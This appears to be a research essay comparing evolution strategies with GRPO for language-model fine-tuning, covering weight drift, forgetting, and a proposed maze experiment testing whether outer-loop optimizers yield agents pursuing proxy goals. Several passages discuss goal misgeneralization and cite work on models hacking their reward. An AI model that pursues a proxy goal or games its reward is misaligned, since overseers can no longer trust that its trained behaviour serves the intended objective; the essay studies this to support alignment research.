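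Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, made a broader comparison with a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. They first trained it on each of four tasks separately. The table shows the original model's accuracy and how many percentage points each method added:

| Task | Original accuracy | Gain, GRPO | Gain, ES after 100 updates | Gain, ES after 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
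| Countdown | 20.5% | +54.0 | +54.6 | +58.1 |
| Math | 61.8% | +7.0 | +10.6 | +12.2 |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | +11.5 | +4.7 | +13.1 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 83.7% | +2.9 | +3.5 | +4.4 |

ES and GRPO reached similar accuracies, but Hoy and colleagues estimate that ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO with 100 updates and 11 times as much with 300.

They then trained the model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 ES updates per task. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. The choice of test can therefore change which method appears to forget more.

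For a more general measure of drift, Hoy and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the models before and after each stage of training. They divided the average change on the three other tasks by the change on the task being trained. This ratio averaged 0.53 for ES (standard deviation 0.41) and 0.23 for GRPO (standard deviation 0.11). By this measure ES changed the model's answers more broadly, but with only three random seeds per method, the gap between the averages is about 1.3 times its standard error, which is too small to establish a difference.

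The difference in the weights is much clearer. At the end of each stage, ES had moved them 87 to 107 times as far from their original values as GRPO had.

### A random walk in the weights

Hoy and colleagues explain this distance as a random walk. Consider a weight that has no effect on the reward. The perturbations of that weight are unrelated to the scores, so each ES update moves it up or down at random, with a variance of α²/*N*. Here α is the step size and *N* is the number of perturbations per update. Variances add up over updates and over weights. If almost all of the model's *d* weights behave this way, then after *T* updates the expected squared distance from the original weights θ₀ is

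$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}$$

In the experiment, α was 0.00075, *N* was 30 and *d* was about 4.02 billion. The formula predicts a distance of 86.8 after the first 100 updates and 173.7 after all 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. In longer runs with two models, the squared distance grew at a rate within 4% of the prediction.

The formula for the distance doesn't include the reward, so an ES that received random scores would move the model about as far. One can therefore tell almost nothing from the distance about what the model has learned. An idealized gradient method would leave irrelevant weights unchanged. GRPO's distance did level off after about 50 updates, but its learning rate was also shrinking. Hoy and colleagues note that earlier research found similar random-walk behavior in the evolution of influenza viruses and in networks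 trained by ordinary gradient descent.

The random walk also explains how two models' weights can be far apart while the models perform equally well. Suppose accuracy is perfect whenever a weight *x* equals 1, regardless of a second weight *y*. GRPO might end at (1, 0) and ES at (1, 100). Every point on the line between them has *x* = 1, so accuracy is perfect there too. Hoy and colleagues tested this by mixing the weights of their ES and GRPO models in different proportions. The mixed models' accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the two original models' accuracies, although the two methods had moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions.

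Another task might work only while *y* is below 50, and the ES would then damage performance on that task without losing any reward. This could plausibly explain the forgetting. When Hoy and colleagues moved the original model's weights in the ES's direction, accuracy on other tasks fell much as it did in random directions. Accuracy fell faster in GRPO's direction, but GRPO moves the weights only about a hundredth as far as the ES does.

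Two models can have different goals even if accuracy doesn't drop anywhere along a path between them. In the earlier example of an agent that can seek red things or doors, drives of (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) both give a loss of zero, as does every mixture of the two. The path shows only that the training score doesn't distinguish the two models or any between them.

### Why the studies disagree about forgetting

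If forgetting comes from a random walk, it should depend on the ES settings. The expected distance walked doubles if the number of updates quadruples, and halves if the population quadruples. Hoy and colleagues found marked losses on earlier tasks with 300 updates per task and much smaller ones with 100. Even with 100, average Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after Countdown training to 64.9% after the fourth task, while accuracy with GRPO hardly changed.

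A larger population might reduce the drift. Dailey and colleagues measured single ES updates on Sudoku puzzles and found that the improvement per update stopped growing at a population of about 30, while the updates kept getting shorter as they added perturbations. Past that point, extra perturbations would reduce the drift without slowing progress per update, but each update would take more compute.

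*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and GRPO on four models, using equal amounts of computation. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet single-answer accuracy on tasks outside the training set never fell by more than 2.7 points. Returning most of the weights to their original values, while keeping only the larger changes, also reduced accuracy on the trained task only slightly. Most of the movement was apparently irrelevant to that task, as the random-walk account predicts.

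They suggest that the forgetting in Abdi and colleagues' study came from overfitting a small training set of 200 examples. That may be part of the explanation, but Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task. They saw no overfitting when they trained on each task separately, yet general knowledge still declined when they trained on the four tasks in sequence.

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) studied this forgetting further in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. A summary of their work, *Preventing forgetting in LLM training with evolution strategies*, reports that performance on earlier tasks often recovered as ES training continued, and that reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. This suggests that some of the reported forgetting is temporary, and that a single test at the end of training can exaggerate or miss it.

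GRPO can also lose abilities in a way that tests of a single answer don't reveal. It raises the probability of answers that already succeed, and rarer correct answers can disappear. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, looked for this by sampling many answers to each problem. They compared a seven-billion-parameter model trained with ES against a public model that another team had trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. The table counts the problems that each model gained or lost the ability to solve:

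| Problem set | Gained, ES | Gained, RL | Lost, ES | Lost, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

On more than a quarter of the problems it lost, the reinforcement-learning model gave almost the same wrong answer every time. Different teams had trained the two models, so they differed in more than the optimizer. But Ba and colleagues found a similar pattern with equal computation. GRPO improved single answers more on average, while ES did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts. Their result matters because they don't work at Cognizant, the company promoting ES for this purpose, while Qiu, Hayes, Schweighofer and Dailey all do.

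The findings about forgetting are therefore less contradictory than they look. ES makes many small, undirected changes to the weights that can weaken unrelated skills, especially in long runs with small populations. GRPO changes them much less but can narrow the range of answers the model gives.

### What drift implies about goals

The drift shows that a reward leaves much of a model's behavior undetermined, and that the optimizer influences how that behavior changes. It does not show that ES gives a model different goals. A model that loses 4 points on a general-knowledge test has lost some knowledge, which is different from acquiring a new goal. A random walk is also unlikely to produce a new goal, because that would probably require many weights to change in a coordinated way. It could more easily weaken a tendency established by earlier training, such as honesty or a refusal to help with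 crimes, but none of these studies tested for that.

KL divergence is a poor measure of goals for a similar reason. A model that begins every reply with a new greeting can have a large divergence and the same goals as before, while one that has learned to lie on one question in ten thousand might have an average divergence close to zero. Low drift under GRPO therefore does not guarantee that the model's goals are unchanged.

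Drift in particular directions may be more informative than total drift. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks at the few directions that account for most of the weight change in gradient-based training. These directions shifted substantially more in runs where the model hacked its reward than in clean runs. Keeping the updates within directions taken from a clean run delayed the hacking.

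Total distance would be useless as a warning sign under ES, because the random walk makes up nearly all of it. It would be better to look at the parts of the network that depart from the random walk. Hoy and colleagues found the clearest departures in the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and Ba and colleagues also found many of the largest ES changes there. In the two models Ba and colleagues examined, GRPO's largest changes were in the layers that represent input tokens or choose output tokens. The two optimizers thus seem to change different parts of the network most, but no one has tested whether this leads the models to pursue different goals.

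## How to run a fair swap and measure the inner goals

No study appears to have used meta-gradients, an evolution strategy (ES) and a genetic algorithm (GA) as outer loops on the same tasks and then tested what goals the resulting learners pursue. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of discovering learning rules, but they measured returns rather than goals and didn't use a GA to tune the same parameters. The compute required also limited them to one outer run per rule.

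A small version of the missing experiment would take little compute. It could use the maze where doors are normally red. In each lifetime, a new agent with random weights would learn from a reward function that gives points for reaching doors, red objects, keys, corners and so on. The outer loop would adjust these point values to increase the number of doors the agent reaches in its lifetime. After outer training, researchers would put agents in mazes that contain a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

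### What to keep the same

All three optimizers should tune the same points, for the same learning rule, on the same mazes. In the main comparison, each should score learners over their whole lifetime, start every learner untrained, and pass on only the points. Each set of three runs, one per optimizer, should start from the same reward function, because the starting point alone can determine which of two equally good goals a learner gets.

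Each optimizer has its own settings, such as a step size or a mutation scale. Researchers should spend the same amount of computation tuning each optimizer, and choose the settings by outer score without looking at the inner goals. Otherwise the comparison could mostly measure how well each team tuned its favorite method.

In a maze, the meta-gradient is a noisy estimate. A first version of the experiment could avoid this noise by having the agent choose between two objects instead of walking to one. A program can then calculate the expected score exactly, so the meta-gradient has no sampling noise.

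### Equal compute and equal score

Suppose a few training mazes contain blue doors, and learners seek red objects until they score above 80% of the maximum, then begin to prefer doors. With equal compute, meta-gradients might reach 95% and a GA only 70%. The GA would seem to favor the proxy of seeking red objects, although the learners trained with meta-gradients also sought red objects when they scored 70%.

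Stopping both at 70% would remove this error but introduce another. Anyone who used meta-gradients in practice would keep training past 70%, so the comparison would describe learners that nobody would deploy. Goals can also change after the score stops rising, as training drifts among equally good solutions. Researchers should therefore save the outer parameters at several scores and several compute budgets, and plot the rate of proxy-seeking against both. They should remeasure each score on new lifetimes, since a noisy score can cross a threshold by chance.

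Equal scores don't guarantee similar solutions. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with random sampling among networks that all classified their training images perfectly. Every weight was either 1 or −1. Perfect networks are too rare to find by guessing, so Pakman and colleagues used a random walk through the possible weights to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The table shows test accuracy for their basic network on handwritten digits:

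| Training images | Typical random network | Stochastic gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

The gap generally shrank as the data grew, though not at every step for every network. This suggests that the optimizer matters most when training leaves a lot undetermined, although the result is about test accuracy, not goals. A swap experiment should therefore vary the number of training mazes.

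Gradient methods can also differ. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), which studies financial forecasting, finds that the choice of optimizer can matter even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimizers too much by their speed. In one example, a small network learned three scrambled versions of the handwritten digits in turn. It forgot less of the earlier versions with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how weights interact, than with two more common gradient methods.

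If ES and meta-gradients produce different goals, we therefore need to know whether they differ more than two gradient methods do.

### Controls

Each of these controls tests one explanation for a difference between optimizers:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| ES with the short window that truncated backpropagation uses | The window, not the optimizer, causes the difference |
| Meta-gradients through the whole lifetime, on short tasks | The same explanation, with the other optimizer |
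| ES at several values of σ | Blurring the outer objective causes it |
| Meta-gradients with added noise | Noise causes it, with or without selection |
| Random search | One goal is simply more common among good solutions |
| Two gradient optimizers, such as Adam and plain gradient descent | Any two optimizers would differ this much |

Jackson and colleagues' comparison lacks an ES with a short window. Adding that condition, together with the second control, gives all four combinations of optimizer and window length. If the learners' goals vary with window length but not with the optimizer, window length causes the difference.

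If the rate of proxy-seeking under ES approaches the rate under the meta-gradient as σ shrinks, blurring probably explains the difference. Runs with a small σ may need larger populations to reach the same score.

The experiment needs two kinds of noisy meta-gradient, one with noise added after each update to test for drift, and one computed at a randomly perturbed point to test for blurring. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes meta-gradient learning with Gaussian noise in the updates of both loops, and derives a limit on how much worse the learner can do on unfamiliar tasks. A swap of outer optimizers should add noise only to the outer loop, because noise in the inner loop would change the learner.

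Random search draws reward functions until one reaches the target score. Suppose 70% of the successful ones produce red-seekers. If a GA also gives 70% and meta-gradients give 40%, the GA probably adds no bias of its own, and the gradient method's result needs explaining. If one reward function in a thousand reaches the target, each success takes about a thousand draws. Random search is practical with a dozen outer parameters but probably hopeless when the outer parameters are the weights of a large network.

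### Varying the size of the genome

The number of outer parameters may matter more than the optimizer. A genome of twelve numbers can only shape behavior through a few general drives, while one that sets every weight can store responses directly. Published comparisons often change the optimizer and the number of parameters together. For example, Goldie and colleagues used meta-gradients for a learning rule with about 200,000 parameters and an evolution strategy for one with about 1,000.

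One way to separate them is to have the outer loop choose the agent's starting weights through a fixed random matrix *P*:

$$w = w_0 + P g$$

Here *g* is the genome and *w* is the full set of starting weights. Each optimizer could run with genomes of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 entries while the agent's network stays the same.

Increasing the genome from 10 entries to 1,000 also changes the ES, because at a constant σ its perturbations become ten times as long. Researchers could run one series with a constant σ and another with a constant perturbation length, to separate the effect of longer perturbations from the effect of genome size.

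### How to tell which goal an agent has

The standard test comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). Goal misgeneralization means that an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video games in which a proxy coincided with the reward, then changed the games to separate the two. They used a single training loop, in which PPO trained the network directly.

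In CoinRun, the agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere, agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

They ran three other versions of the test:

- Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
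- Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time.
- Agents received a reward for opening chests, which takes a key each time. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

An agent can reach the true goal by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin on its way to the end of the level. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline implies. These agents may therefore have been weakly attracted to the coin, which the label "proxy-seeking" would hide.

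An agent's internal value estimates can suggest a different goal from its behavior. The CoinRun agents had a second network, the critic, that estimated future reward. Its estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agents that reached it walked straight through all 114 times and kept moving right.

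They also proposed a formal way to separate a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares how well two kinds of explanation predict an agent's path τ:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum covers agents that pursue some reward *R*, the second covers arbitrary rules *d* for choosing actions, and η is the prior weight in each. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

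### Levels where the goal and the proxy conflict

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this test more precise. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. A fraction α of the training levels is distinguishing, and α can be zero.

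Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average, so if α is smaller than the optimizer's margin of error, training may never correct it. The alternative is to minimize the agent's worst regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score on a level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent's regret on a level is the best achievable expected score minus the agent's own expected score. If an agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so training that selects high-regret levels will keep choosing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its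 level.

They tested this in three grid worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' games. Training on randomly drawn levels produced proxy-seeking until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. Training on high-regret levels usually worked with fewer distinguishing levels. For example, when the cheese was normally in one corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with only 1% distinguishing levels.

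These methods depended on good estimates of regret. In the keys-and-chests world, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best possible score from the agent's own past results. When it was given the true best score, it avoided proxy-seeking in all three worlds at every positive α tested. At α = 0, it could succeed only if it could create distinguishing levels itself.

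Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that low scores came from agents pursuing the proxy goal and not from incompetence. Agents that failed on distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary ones. On the distinguishing levels, agents reached the corner or the dish more often as they reached the cheese less often. For keys and chests, where the proxy is harder to define, the researchers counted how many keys the agents carried.

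The maze with red doors needs the same checks. Each test maze should have three possible outcomes: the agent reaches the blue door, reaches the red object, or reaches neither. Other mazes should contain only one of the two, to show that the agent can find each. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that an agent that plans better toward a biased goal can do more damage. An optimizer that produces more capable agents might therefore appear to produce worse goals.

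Pilot runs should also find a setting in which about half the learners seek the proxy. If every optimizer produced only proxy-seekers, the experiment couldn't detect a difference. One way to adjust that share is to change how attractive the proxy is. In the world where the cheese normally lay on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish a more attractive proxy by giving agents six identical copies of the information about its location.

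### Two places for a proxy to enter

In nested learning, an agent can learn to seek redness because the outer loop produces a reward for redness, or because it produces a reward for doors and every door the agent has seen is red. The tests by Langosco and by Abdel Sadek cover only the second kind of proxy, which arises in direct training.

To tell whether a proxy goal comes from the reward function or from inner learning, researchers could test two groups of agents with the same evolved or meta-learned reward. The first group would learn in ordinary mazes and then face a blue door with learning switched off. The second would learn from scratch in mazes with doors of all colors. If the first group seeks red objects and the second seeks doors, the reward function is sound and inner learning produced the proxy. Because all the outer optimizers share the same inner learner, such proxies could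 hide a difference between the rewards those optimizers found.

When the outer loop tunes starting weights, there is no learned reward to test this way. Researchers should instead test the agent before and after it learns in ordinary mazes, and give it no reward during the tests, because the task's own reward could retrain it.

### Comparing whole sets of preferences

One choice between a door and a red object reveals little about an agent's other preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, sometimes followed by a second object. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects in new mazes, with 100 trials per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first or whether it reached neither.

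They summarized each agent's choices by giving every object a score *s*, as chess ratings do for players:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If an agent chooses *A* over *B* 73% of the time and *B* over *C* 73% of the time, the formula predicts that it will choose *A* over *C* 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 90% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second.

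With such scores, researchers could measure how far apart two agents are, then check whether agents from different outer optimizers differ more than agents from separate runs of the same one. This method also guards against drawing conclusions from a single pair of features. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced agents more than color, while Langosco and colleagues' agents followed color. Both teams trained image-processing networks with PPO, so details of the environment or network may have determined which feature had more influence. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they couldn't measure variation between runs.

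When the outer loop tunes a reward function, we can also compare the rewards directly. The raw numbers can mislead, because doubling every reward changes no choices. Consider three reward functions:

| Reward function | One door | One red object | Choice between one door and two red objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | Door |
| B | 6 | 2 | Door |
| C | 3 | 2 | Red objects |

Rewards A and C look more alike than A and B do, but A and B define the same preferences. A better way to compare two rewards is to find the best behavior under one and score it under the other. The door is the best choice under A, but it earns 3 under C, where the best choice earns 4, so the loss is 25%. The loss between A and B is zero. Researchers should make this comparison with a planner that finds the best behavior exactly. They should also train ordinary agents, since rewards affect exploration too.

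As Metoyer's reset action showed, an agent may also fail because a reward stops guiding it, not because it successfully pursues something else.

### How many outer runs

Reinforcement learning results vary so much between runs that comparing only a few can be misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. Splitting the runs into two groups of five gave an apparently significant difference (p = 0.0016).

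Suppose one outer optimizer produces proxy-seekers in 50% of its runs and another in 80%. With three runs each, there is a 35% chance that the first will show at least as many proxy-seekers as the second. The usual formula for the number of runs needed, which appears in *Statistical primer*, is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{0.975}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{0.8}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

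The two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their average is 0.65. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the *z* values are 1.960 and 0.842. The top of the fraction is (1.322 + 0.539)², or 3.46. Dividing by 0.3² gives 38.5, so each optimizer needs 39 runs. Smaller differences need many more:

| First optimizer | Second optimizer | Runs per optimizer |
|---|---|---|
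| 50% | 90% | 20 |
| 50% | 80% | 39 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |

Comparing three optimizers in pairs takes three tests, each of which could produce a false result by chance. *Reduce or not reduce*, a guide to sample sizes in animal experiments, recommends a stricter significance level for such cases. Dividing the 5% level by three raises the number of runs needed from 39 to 52. The guide also recommends comparing two proportions with Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative and would need about 58 runs.

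Measuring what an optimizer tends to find requires separate outer runs. Twenty agents that learn from the same reward function show what that reward does, but they count as only one run of the optimizer. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) note in *How Many Random Seeds?* that the actual error rates of the usual statistical tests can differ from the nominal ones when the data don't meet the tests' assumptions, so a pilot study should check how the results are distributed.

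Finding no significant difference would not show that the optimizers are equivalent. If both rates are really 50%, it would take about 107 runs per optimizer to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

Checking that the scores match also takes many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs in reinforcement learning for language models. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99 runs per group, while 39 runs per group would reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more.

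Whether this is affordable depends on the inner learner. With Metoyer's setup, 58 searches would cost about $1,300 per optimizer. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study, a single training run took 40 to 110 minutes on a high-end GPU. At 40 minutes per run, 58 searches with as many runs as Metoyer's would take more than 55,000 GPU-hours per optimizer.

### What each position predicts

The rival views about where inner goals come from lead to different predictions:

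| What mainly determines the goal | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Selection for score, by any method | At equal scores, optimizers differ no more than two groups of runs of the same optimizer |
| Blurring of the outer objective | Proxy-seeking changes with σ and approaches the meta-gradient's rate as σ shrinks |
| Drift between equally good goals | Runs of a GA differ more from one another than runs of meta-gradients, even with small mutations |
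| The length of the window | Any optimizer given a short window finds the same short-term proxies |
| The size of the genome | Goals differ more between genome sizes than between optimizers |
| The training data | A small increase in the share of blue doors has more effect than any change of optimizer |

The first result would support applying lessons from natural selection to gradient descent. If a large difference between optimizers remained after all the controls, it would count against doing so, at least when predicting which proxies to expect.

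The last row extends Pope's view of gradient methods to evolution. Researchers could express the optimizer's effect in the same units as the data's effect. The optimizer is a minor influence if replacing meta-gradients with a GA changes proxy-seeking by as much as raising the share of blue doors from 0 to 0.1%, and a major one if matching that change requires raising the share to 10%.

Researchers should report the distribution of proxy-seeking across runs as well as the average, because drift can change individual runs without changing their average.

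Several of these predictions could be correct at once. For example, the window might explain most of the difference in exploration, while genome size explains most of the difference in simple drives. It would help to publish the predictions before the experiment and state how large a difference would count as important.

### How far toy results would carry

A maze experiment would be better evidence about optimizers than about natural selection as a whole, because it has a fixed outer objective and starts with a learning algorithm that people designed. If the GA and meta-gradients produced the same goals, that would weaken the claim that selection as such produces unusual goals, but it would not rule out that ecology or the long process that built the brain produces them.

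For large language models, the main obstacle is that their training mostly has one loop and starts from a vast amount of text. Pakman and colleagues' results suggest that differences between optimizers may shrink as the amount of data grows, although their largest training set had 600 images. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may be closer to the small-data case. More data doesn't help if none of it distinguishes the goal from the proxy.

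Specific rates of proxy-seeking should carry over least, because the share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent it already varied about tenfold among Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three small worlds. The direction of an effect could carry further if it held across several kinds of task and didn't shrink as the networks got larger. The next step would be to fine-tune one copy of a small language model with ES and another with a gradient method, using questions where a harmless cue always accompanies the right answer, and then test both on questions where the cue and the right answer are separated. That would compare the optimizers in direct training. A nested version would also need an outer loop that shapes how the model learns from each new task.
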